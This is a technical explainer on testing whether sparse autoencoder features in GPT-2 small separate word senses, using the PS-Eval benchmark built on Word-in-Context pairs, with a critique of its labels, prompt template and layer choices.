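# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features separate word senses with word-in-context data

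## Sparse autoencoders, polysemantic features and words with several meanings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. These items are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are a core tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

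Nobody has a list of the things a language model represents, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. One partial check uses words with more than one meaning. "Space" can mean the region beyond the atmosphere or the gap between two teeth. If features follow meaning, those two uses should activate different features, while two uses that both mean a gap should activate the same one. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called PS-Eval.

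### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly through attention, a mechanism that brings in information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. An SAE takes these activations as input (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that PS-Eval uses by default, has twelve layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

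GPT-2 starts with the same input vector for the token "space" whether it means outer space or a gap between teeth. Any difference between the two senses has to come from the surrounding words, which the model mixes in layer by layer. An SAE's input is the activation after some of this mixing, so it can separate the senses only if the model has already begun to represent them differently.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

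Interpreting an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

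The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore store more properties than it has dimensions, though with some interference, so that when one property is present, others look faintly present too. This interference does little harm if few properties occur at the same time.

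Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network that had to fit five properties into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent about nine times in ten, it represented all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Any axis through that pentagon overlaps with the directions of several properties, so a neuron lying along it responds to several of them and is polysemantic. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

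A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts the next token correctly for A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron does better. This was one reason they gave up on building language models with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary ones.

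### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. Write **x** for an activation with *n* numbers. The encoder turns it into a list of feature activations:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template for one feature. The better **x** matches the template, the larger that feature's activation strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is never negative. The vectors **b** are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from what is left:

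$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature *i* in the model's activation space. The direction is fixed after training, but the feature's strength varies from token to token.

The number of features divided by *n* is the expansion ratio. PS-Eval's default is 32, which for GPT-2 small means 24,576 features for 768 numbers. Bricken and colleagues tried ratios from 1 to 256 and looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

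With so many more features than numbers, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum of directions. The problem becomes solvable only if the answer must consist mostly of zeros, and the training loss pushes towards such answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activation strengths times a chosen weight λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

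Researchers care about L0, the average number of features active on a token, but they penalise the L1 sum because L0 changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the side effects of this substitution. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as their number, so the SAE systematically underestimates strengths. An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing anything else by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Training usually prevents this by holding each direction at length one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range for L0.

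The function σ decides which features stay active, and three versions recur in this literature:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and lets every positive value through, however small.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the *k* largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly and removes the need for an L1 penalty.
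- JumpReLU, the proposal of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

For a given set of weights, ReLU and TopK select the same top feature, since neither changes which value is largest. If SAEs trained with the two functions behave differently in a word-sense test that looks only at the top feature, the difference must come from what they learned during training.

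There is some evidence that the method works as intended. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. SAE features scored well above neurons and random directions in the early layers, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them, and other features handled those in "we'll" and "don't". Clean features like these can track spelling and grammar as easily as meaning.

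### What reconstruction error and L0 leave out

TopK and JumpReLU attracted attention because they reconstruct activations better than ReLU at the same L0. Reconstruction error and L0 are natural criteria for comparing them because both are easy to compute, but neither measures meaning.

Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1, which has a separate feature for every activation the model could produce. Its reconstruction is perfect and it could not be sparser, but it explains nothing, because two uses of the same word in the same sense would share no features.

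In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reason to think that the problem also affects real SAEs, which are finite. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each sample. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct L0. When all directions were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, a TopK variant called BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The ordinary TopK SAE found 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

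Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which some directions were far rarer than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. SAEs with matching reconstruction and sparsity scores therefore differed about fivefold in how many of the true directions they recovered. The weaker ones would probably miss a rare sense of a common word.

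On real models, the same group compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions, in which they froze the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). The loosest of these baselines is only partly random, though, because it lets a direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with some target that training has found. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat a good score on the standard measures as proof of meaningful features.

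Reconstruction error can also mislead when one component of a model's activation is much larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an SAE that captures this component can look accurate even if it reconstructs the rest badly. The underlying problem is that the true features of a language model are unknown, so there is nothing to check an SAE's features against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would track the quality of an SAE and found nothing satisfactory. Three years later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the field still relies on proxies because the true features are unknown.

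### Words with several meanings

People can say whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, so word meanings provide a small set of known answers for checking features. A word is *polysemous* if it has several meanings, as "space" does in English, regardless of how a network represents it. *Polysemantic* describes a neuron or feature that responds to several unrelated things, such as the neuron that responded to HTTP requests and Korean text, even when no ambiguous word is involved.

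PS-Eval links polysemantic features to words with several meanings by assuming that ambiguous words are one natural source of polysemantic activations. This link is loose, because a feature that is active on both senses of "space" might mix the two meanings, or it might detect only the token "space" and so be monosemantic.

The idea of finding word senses with sparse codes is older than SAEs for language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked with static word vectors, which give each word one vector for all its uses. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately:

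$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that use that sense. To recover the senses, they wrote every word vector as a sum of at most five items from a shared list of about 2,000, which they called atoms of discourse. For "tie", the method returned atoms for clothing, league seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring, plus a mistaken one for opera singers.

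Arora and colleagues also tested how well their method could pick out a word's true senses from 20 candidates. When it chose four per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about the level of non-native English speakers. The atoms give a list of the senses a word *can* have, but a further calculation from the surrounding words was needed to identify the sense used in a particular sentence.

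Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the approach to activations that depend on context. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a twelve-layer language model, and tracked individual dictionary items from layer to layer. At the input, one item was active on the word "left" in every sense. By layer 2 it was active mostly on "left" as in "departed", and by layer 4 its strongest activations were all on that sense. A simple classifier that used only this item's activation at layer 4 to predict whether "left" was a verb had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech.

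The labels in that experiment separate verbs from everything else, so the striking score measures grammar at least as much as meaning. Elsewhere, the senses separate less cleanly than Yun and colleagues report. They describe one item as the noun "light", meaning the thing that makes objects visible, but one of their three printed examples for it is a light-brown Volkswagen, where "light" describes a colour.

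The word-sense test checks SAEs on many words, using pairs of sentences from a dataset called Word-in-Context (WiC). The sentences in each pair share a target word, and human labels mark whether it has the same meaning in both. The experimenter runs the language model on each sentence, passes the target word's activation at one layer through the SAE's encoder, and records the feature with the highest activation. This top feature should be the same for both sentences in a same-meaning pair, such as "space" in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. It should differ in a different-meaning pair, such as "space" in the space between someone's teeth and in a spacewalk. The test needs both kinds of pair because an SAE with one feature per activation would get every different-meaning pair right and every same-meaning pair wrong, and an SAE with one feature per spelling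 would do the reverse.

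## Choosing the word pairs

PS-Eval takes its labels from WiC, which takes them from dictionaries. A wrong answer in the test therefore means that the features don't match how a lexicographer divided the word into senses. Depending on the pair, nearly every reader or hardly any would agree with the lexicographer.

### From dictionary examples to labelled pairs

Dictionaries print short example sentences under each sense of a word. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2019) built *WiC* by pairing such sentences. Two sentences from the same sense of a word form a same-meaning pair, and two from different senses form a different-meaning pair. All the target words are nouns or verbs. They started from about 35,000 candidates, two thirds from WordNet, a research database of English word senses, and the rest from Wiktionary, which volunteers write, and VerbNet, a database of verbs. To compare senses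 across the three sources, they used an existing mapping to link Wiktionary and VerbNet to WordNet. They warn that this mapping was not always accurate, though they fixed or removed the problems they found.

WordNet divides meanings very finely. It has more than 40 senses for the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose two senses are close neighbours in WordNet's network, and pairs whose senses share one of 44 broad categories, such as shape or substance. This rule can apply only to different-meaning pairs, so the pruning widened the contrasts in that half of the data and did not affect the same-meaning pairs. The finished dataset has 5,428 training pairs, 638 development pairs and 1,400 test pairs, each set split equally between same-meaning and different-meaning pairs.

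This design defeats any method that ignores context. A static word vector, the kind that Arora and colleagues decomposed, is identical in both sentences, so the two copies always have perfect similarity. The method therefore gives the same answer for every pair, whatever the cut-off, and is right on half of them. Stanford Contextual Word Similarity, an older dataset of human similarity ratings, lacks this protection because only 8% of its pairs repeat a word. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that static vectors correlated with its ratings at 0.65. Individual raters correlated with the average of the other raters at only 0.52.

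A model can do much better than chance on WiC without seeing the target word. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, hid the target in both sentences and trained BERT on the remaining text. It still got 65% of the pairs right, most of its accuracy with the word visible. People who saw the same masked sentences got 61%. One pair, labelled "different", uses "breed" in a new breed of entrepreneurs and in the breed of a tulip. A person who could not see the word guessed "type", which fits both sentences, and reasonably answered "same". BERT answered "different" whether the sentences contained "breed", a blank or "type".

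The top features on "breed" might also differ just because one sentence is about business and the other about flowers, so an SAE could pass a pair like this without distinguishing the word's senses. Same-meaning pairs expose this problem only when their sentences differ in topic. In WiC's pair for "window", for example, the word means a period of time in both sentences, but one is about catching thieves and the other about working on a lawn in clear weather. An experimenter can check more directly by replacing "breed" with "type" and seeing whether the top features still differ.

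### How often people agree with the labels

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave four annotators 100 test pairs each, without telling them how many senses a word had or what they were. The annotators matched 79% to 82% of the labels, with an average of 80%. On a sample of the pairs dropped in pruning, two annotators averaged 57%, so the pruning removed many unclear cases.

The 80% figure is usually treated as the ceiling for WiC scores, but it isn't a firm limit. The annotators were not lexicographers, and they judged whether the two uses would belong to the same dictionary entry. Many dictionaries put related senses under one entry, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers to that question. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also expected people to do substantially better if they could see the list of senses.

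A program can score well on WiC without understanding the sentences if it can look them up in WordNet. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, found both senses this way for about half the test pairs and guessed on the rest. They scored 76.1%, when the best language-model system had reached 72.1%. Since guesses are right about half the time, the lookup must have been almost always right when it found both sentences. An SAE that scored well above 80% would match WordNet's sense distinctions more closely than ordinary readers do, which may not be desirable.

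### What the GPT-2 filter keeps

Minegishi and colleagues kept only the WiC pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so they have exactly one activation to read for each use of the word. The dataset they released on Hugging Face has 556 pairs for each label, or 1,112 in total, which is about 15% of WiC.

The selection also changed the mix of nouns and verbs. About half of WiC's training pairs target a verb, but among the first hundred rows of the released file, all of them different-meaning pairs, 91 target nouns and only 9 target verbs. In all hundred rows, the target has the same form in both sentences. Verbs change form more than nouns do ("justify", "justifies"), so a requirement for matching forms would explain the shortage of verbs. Nouns are also easier to disambiguate. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) reports that a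 large BERT model, choosing among WordNet senses, had an F1 score of 75.1% on nouns and 63.2% on verbs. A good result on PS-Eval therefore mostly reflects performance on common nouns.

Minegishi and colleagues call PS-Eval model-independent, and they also ran it on SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. These models use different tokenizers from GPT-2, but they describe no new filtering for either. A word that is one token in GPT-2 may be several tokens in another model, which then has several activations for it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "torrent" into "tor" and "rent". A left-to-right model processes "tor" before "rent", so its activation at "tor" could just as well belong to "tornado". Pythia and Gemma both scored close to 50% accuracy on PS-Eval, and split target words may account for part of that.

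About 22% of WiC's test pairs had a target that was split into pieces because it was outside the vocabulary of the models that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tried, and they averaged the activations of the pieces. Raganato, Pasini and colleagues (2020) used the first piece in *XL-WiC*, their extension of WiC to twelve more languages. This is reasonable for their models, which are bidirectional, but it would be a poor choice for GPT-2, whose activations at the first piece can't depend on the rest of the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used the last piece, where the activations of either kind of model can depend on the whole word, so they needed no single-token filter.

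Rerunning the filter for each new model produces a different set of words each time, which makes the models' scores hard to compare. Using only the words that no model's tokenizer splits solves this, but the resulting set is smaller and leans even more towards common words.

### Clear and doubtful contrasts

All the rows below carry the label "different".

| Row | Target | One use | The other use |
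|---|---|---|---|
| EN_656 | rock | "a stick of rock" | "He threw a rock at me" |
| EN_648 | ball | "The ball was already emptying out" | "The ball rolled into the corner pocket" |
| EN_834 | torrent | "a torrent of inquiries" | "A torrent of abuse" |
| EN_876 | feast | "a feast to celebrate the harvest" | "The Thanksgiving feast" |
| EN_321 | connection | "connection between overeating and obesity" | "a connection between eating that pickle and having that nightmare" |

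The first two rows suit the test because the word clearly changes meaning. The rock in a stick from Brighton is a sweet, and the ball that emptied out before the fire alarm was a dance. The other three have no obvious difference in meaning. For example, the Thanksgiving feast is a feast to celebrate the harvest. Some such rows may come from the imperfect mapping between dictionaries, and others from distinctions that the pruning missed.

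If the top feature is the same for both uses of "torrents", PS-Eval counts an error, though most readers would call the answer correct. Rows like this lower the score of an SAE whose features follow ordinary meaning. They also raise the score of an SAE that splits meanings too finely, such as one with separate features for torrents of questions and torrents of insults.

The "ball" row has a different problem because both sentences begin with "The ball". A left-to-right model has the same input up to that word, so its activation there is identical in both sentences and no SAE could separate them at that point. Pairs like this are usable only if the experimenter takes the activation from a position after the rest of the sentence.

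Both sentences in a pair are supposed to use the word as the same part of speech, so that part of speech can't be used to tell the senses apart, as it could in the experiment by Yun and colleagues on "left". Most pairs meet this condition. One exception is EN_669, which lists "light" as a noun in both sentences, although in the second, people played as long as it was light, and the word looks like an adjective. A feature for adjectives could separate that pair.

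### Repeated words and sentences

In WiC's development and test sets, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados allowed at most three pairs per word and used no sentence twice. They did not apply these limits to the training set, which PS-Eval evidently draws on. In PS-Eval's first hundred rows, "life" is the target six times and "space" four times. Only five of the eight sentences in the "space" rows are different. The sentence about astronauts without a tether appears in two rows, as does the one about an open space in the jungle. "Pottery was his life" and "He threw a rock at me" also appear twice.

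The 1,112 pairs are therefore not independent. If the SAE has an odd top feature on the astronaut sentence, it affects every pair containing that sentence, and the uncertainty around the score has to allow for this. The annotators who scored 80% worked on the test part, where each word appears only a few times, so that human ceiling may not apply to PS-Eval's own selection, for which nobody has published a human score.

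### Is WiC the same task as word sense disambiguation?

Word sense disambiguation is the older task of choosing a word's sense in a sentence from a fixed list. WiC uses no list, and the task is only to decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. Raganato and colleagues describe WiC as a reformulation of the older task, but Martelli and colleagues, who built a later dataset called MCL-WiC, consider the two entirely distinct.

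Hauer and Kondrak argue that WiC and word sense disambiguation are equivalent, because a solution to either can be converted into a solution to the other. A disambiguation system can solve a WiC question by tagging the word in each sentence and checking whether the tags match. A WiC system can disambiguate a word by comparing its sentence with one example sentence for each listed sense and choosing the sense for which the answer is "same". Both conversions assume that two uses have the same meaning exactly when they have the same dictionary sense.

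WiC cannot test this assumption because its labels come from dictionary senses. Hauer and Kondrak instead used MCL-WiC, whose annotators chose and labelled the pairs by hand. They calculated that a disambiguation system with an accuracy of about 80% should get 77.9% of the MCL-WiC pairs right if the assumption holds, and theirs got 78.5%. They also assigned WordNet senses to 60 pairs themselves, and 55 fitted the assumption. They attribute two of the five exceptions to errors in dividing the text into words, two to senses missing from WordNet and one to a wrong label in MCL-WiC.

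The match between the predicted and actual scores is good evidence that human judgements mostly follow WordNet. The explanations for the exceptions are less convincing. If meaning and dictionary sense differed, we would expect people to recognise some senses that WordNet lacks, so counting these cases as faults in WordNet makes the assumption that the two match very hard to refute.

Even if the two tasks are equivalent in principle, a test on a sample of pairs is easier for an SAE than disambiguation would be. Suppose one feature is the most active in two sentences about outer space, and a different feature is the most active in two more. If the dataset pairs only the first two sentences together and the last two together, the SAE gets both pairs right, although it has no single feature for the sense. Hauer and Kondrak's conversion needs correct answers for whichever sentences it compares,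 but PS-Eval checks only the few combinations in WiC.

### Other sources of pairs

**Unrelated or related senses.** Words with unrelated meanings, like "ball", are homonyms. WiC mixes them with words whose senses are related, such as "heart" for the organ and for the shape on a valentine. PS-Eval includes "rock" both ways, since another row contrasts rock as a material with a rock that someone threw. The senses of a homonym tend to occur in very different contexts, so an SAE that fails to separate them has a serious problem, but success may only show that it tracks topics. Failures on related senses are harder to interpret, because a feature that covers both senses may reflect a real similarity in meaning.

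CoarseWSD-20, from *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, is a good source of clear contrasts. It covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine). Its sentences come from Wikipedia, and each noun's sense is the Wikipedia page it links to. Annotators chose the right sense at least 96% of the time for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%), so label noise would explain very little of a poor SAE score on this dataset.

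The drawback is that the result covers only 20 words, and for some of them one sense is much more common than the others. For "pitcher", the training set has 6,403 sentences about the baseball player and 18 about the container, so an experimenter who draws sentences at random will hardly ever test the second sense. The text is also all in lower case, which removes an easy clue for separating Apple from apples but makes it unlike the text that most language models learn from.

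**Dictionary labels or graded judgements.** The annotators of MCL-WiC consulted several dictionaries, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.968 out of 1. This suggests that people disagree on WiC mostly because they draw the line between senses in different places. Dictionaries help annotators agree on that line without making it any more natural. Hauer and Kondrak still found doubtful labels in MCL-WiC, including one that marks "campaign" as having the same sense in an election campaign and a campaign to change people's behaviour.

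With graded ratings, raters don't have to label each pair as having the same meaning or different meanings. A rater could put the two torrents near the top of a scale, the two rocks near the bottom and the organ and the valentine somewhere between. The experimenter would then test whether uses with more similar meanings share more features. This requires comparing more than the top feature of each use, since two top features either match or don't. Graded ratings are noisy, however. In the older similarity dataset, pairs of raters correlated at just 0.35, which is partly why Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados designed WiC.

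**English or other languages.** XL-WiC has more than 80,000 pairs, and human accuracy on it ranges from 74% in German to 97% in Farsi. This gap reflects how the pairs were built more than differences between the languages. An annotator grouped the Farsi sentences by hand and aimed for distinctions that people find easy. The German, French and Italian pairs come from Wiktionary, which lacks the links between senses that WiC used to remove fine distinctions, so those pairs still contain them. A lower SAE score in German than in Farsi would therefore be weak evidence about how well the features handle German.

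Inflection also causes problems. One same-meaning pair in Danish has "tror" in one sentence and "troede" in the other, the present and past of the verb for "believe". If the top feature differs between the two sentences, the difference in form might be the reason. In the German data, Liu and colleagues found that on average 87% of a word's pairs have the same label, so a trained classifier can often guess the answer from the word alone. An SAE is trained without the labels and cannot exploit this, but a classifier trained on its features could.

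Liu and colleagues prefer a multilingual dataset called AM²iCo, which includes pairs meant to catch models that rely only on context. On its English–Chinese part, people scored 87.9% with the full text and 69% with the target words hidden. However, each pair matches an English word with a word in another language, so it lacks the shared token that makes WiC useful for testing SAEs.

*WiC-TSV* (Breit, Revenko and colleagues, 2020) replaces one of WiC's two sentences with a definition, a list of broader terms, or both. One item asks whether "sewer", in a sentence about work going down the sewer, means someone who sews. Reviewers removed 106 unclear items from the test set, and human accuracy on the general-vocabulary part was 82.1%, little better than on WiC. Each item has only one sentence using the word, so the word's top feature can't be compared across two uses. The dataset is better suited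 to checking whether a feature's written description fits the word's sense in the sentence.

Instead of using WiC's pairs, a test can draw pairs from a sense-tagged corpus such as SemCor, which has about 37,000 sentences in which people have tagged words with their WordNet senses. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs from it, each with at least two senses and at least five sentences per sense. They kept only senses that scored below 0.50 on a standard measure of closeness in WordNet's hierarchy. Moving this limit anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65 did not change the order of their main results. WiC does not allow this check because its pruning is fixed. They also added pairs of different words to separate the effect of meaning from that of word form.

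With five or more sentences per sense, an experimenter can check whether a feature is active across the sentences for one sense and inactive across those for the other. A single strange sentence then affects the result less, and an SAE that uses a different feature for every sentence no longer appears to separate the senses. The sentences are also ordinary running text, whereas some of PS-Eval's examples are as short as "Metal fatigue." A sense-tagged corpus makes the measurement less noisy, but the labels still come from WordNet, whose senses may not be the right ones to look for.

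## Reading feature activations for the target word

PS-Eval reduces each use of a word to its top feature, so the result depends heavily on which activation the experimenter reads. Minegishi and colleagues put the sentence into the template "{context}. The {target word} means". The sentence about teeth becomes "The space between his teeth. The space means". They run the model on this prompt and take the activation **x** at the second mention of the target word, by default at the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. The top feature is the one with the largest value in the SAE encoder's output, $i^*(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\max_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$.

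They say they use the template because the target word is always the second-to-last token, which makes the right activation easy to find. The template also avoids a more serious problem, caused by GPT-2 processing text from left to right.

### Why the word has to come after its context

GPT-2 is a left-to-right model, so its activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The restriction sits in the attention step, which Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write as

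$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which sets how much the row's token draws on the column's token. $V$ holds the information each token supplies, and $\sqrt{d}$ only rescales the scores. The mask $M$ adds 0 to a score if the column's token is the row's token or an earlier one, and −∞ if it comes later. The softmax exponentiates the scores to turn them into weights, so −∞ becomes exactly zero. Every layer applies the same mask, so later words can't influence a token indirectly either.

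The second mention makes pair EN_648 usable, although both of its sentences begin with "The ball":

| Position | Input up to that point, dance | Input up to that point, pool |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | "The ball" | "The ball" |
| Second mention | "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded. The ball" | "The ball rolled into the corner pocket. The ball" |

At the first mention the activations are identical, so the test would always record an error. At the second mention the whole sentence comes before the word, so the activations can differ. The experimenter can still use the first mention in this pair to check the code, because if the two activations there differ by more than rounding error, the code is reading the wrong token.

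Many other pairs have a milder version of the problem. In about 30 of the first hundred rows of PS-Eval, at least one sentence has only "The" or "A" before the target word. In the sentence about teeth, for example, "space" could still mean outer space when it first appears. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that weak separation in a left-to-right model shows weak sensitivity to context only if the experimenter controls for the word's position.

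### What the second mention measures

The template is limited because it tests whether GPT-2 carries a sense over to a later mention of the word, in what looks like the start of a definition, rather than how the model represents the word in ordinary use.

The word "means", which makes the input look like a definition, comes after the target word, so it can't affect the activation there. Deleting it would leave every score unchanged. The input effectively ends with "The space", which a reader would take as referring back to the space in the sentence.

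Adding "The" and the target word after the sentence works well for nouns like "ball", but less well for idioms and verbs. In "He could do ten at a clip. The clip", there is no clip to refer back to. "She didn't get the joke. The get" isn't English, and "The save" suggests a goalkeeper even if the sentence was about saving money. An SAE with good features could fail such pairs because the model's activation no longer reflects the original sense.

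Repeating the whole sentence would avoid this. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) enter a text twice and read the activations from the second copy, where every token comes after the full text. This improved results on a broad benchmark of text representations by over 9% without further training. Kukić and colleagues found gains on tasks that label individual words, such as finding names, though they fine-tuned the models first. Their models had billions of parameters, so the gains may not carry over to GPT-2 small.

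When the sentence is repeated, the awkward verb example becomes "She didn't get the joke. She didn't get", and "get" is still a verb. The change makes no difference for EN_648, because the second copy also begins with "The ball", so the activation is exactly the one that PS-Eval already reads.

With either method, the target word is a repeated token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes many layer 3 features in GPT-2 small that activate on repeated tokens. If one of these is the top feature, the two sentences in a pair will match whether or not the word has the same sense in both.

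An experimenter can test how much the template matters by reading both mentions in pairs where the clue comes before the word, such as "A stick of rock" and "He threw a rock", or "a five-pound beef heart" and "He drew a heart". If the top features differ at the first mention but match at the second, the SAE can separate the senses but the template obscures the difference. If they differ only at the second mention, the difference comes from the words after the target, which may reveal the topic of the sentence as much as the sense of the word.

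First mentions have a drawback too, because the word's position varies from sentence to sentence. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the effect of word order in Llama-3.2-3B using cosine distance, which is 0 when two activations point in the same direction. In the middle layers, the median distance between two unrelated senses of a word was 0.55. For words that only changed places, like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", it was 0.22. Changing the order without changing the sense therefore produced about 40% as much distance as switching between unrelated senses. PS-Eval's template controls position better because the target is always the second word of a new sentence.

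### Choosing the layer, component and token

Scott and colleagues also measured the distance between two senses at each layer of GPT-2 small. For words with unrelated meanings, it averaged 0.069 in the early layers, 0.215 in the middle and 0.167 in the late ones. Senses should be easier for an SAE to separate where their activations are further apart, which favours the middle layers. Scott and colleagues number the layers from 0 and start the middle group at layer 4. Minegishi and colleagues number them from 1, so their default, layer 4, would be layer 3 in Scott and colleagues' numbering, the last of the early group.

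These distances are only a rough guide, because some of the sentences have the same problem as EN_648. In "The bank of the river was muddy", for example, nothing before "bank" indicates a river. In another experiment, Scott and colleagues pair "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing", which are identical through "bank". Running the test at several layers is safer than picking one from this profile.

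An SAE can take as input the residual stream, which is the vector passed from layer to layer, or either of the two vectors that each layer adds to it, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network (MLP). Minegishi and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each. The residual stream is the natural choice for testing whether the model distinguishes two senses at some point, since it contains the word's input vector and everything added so far. The attention output contains only one layer's contribution. If its top features differ between the two uses, that layer is adding different information to them, but the difference may be small compared with what the residual stream already holds. PS-Eval's scores vary with both the layer and the choice among these three vectors.

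**Matching the SAE.** The activations must come from the same model, layer and component as the ones used to train the SAE. Mistakes are easy to miss because the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all have 768 numbers at every layer of GPT-2 small. An SAE trained on one of them will run on any of the others without an error message, but its top feature will be meaningless. Mistakes are more likely because of the two ways of numbering layers, and because the stream leaving one layer is the stream entering the next. Reconstructing the activations as well as encoding them provides a simple check. A reconstruction error much larger than the SAE's published figure indicates a mismatch.

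GPT-2 uses different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space, so searching for the token by its spelling is unreliable. Marques and colleagues recommend locating the word by its character positions, which PS-Eval's data include for the first mention. Their code then takes the word's first token, so it needs changing for words of several tokens, where the last token is the better choice. But the last token can mislead too. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) takes the activation for "corkscrew" from the last of the word's three tokens in Llama-3.1. The input vector at that position is the one for "crew", so in an early layer the top feature could relate more to crews than to corkscrews.

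### What the top feature leaves out

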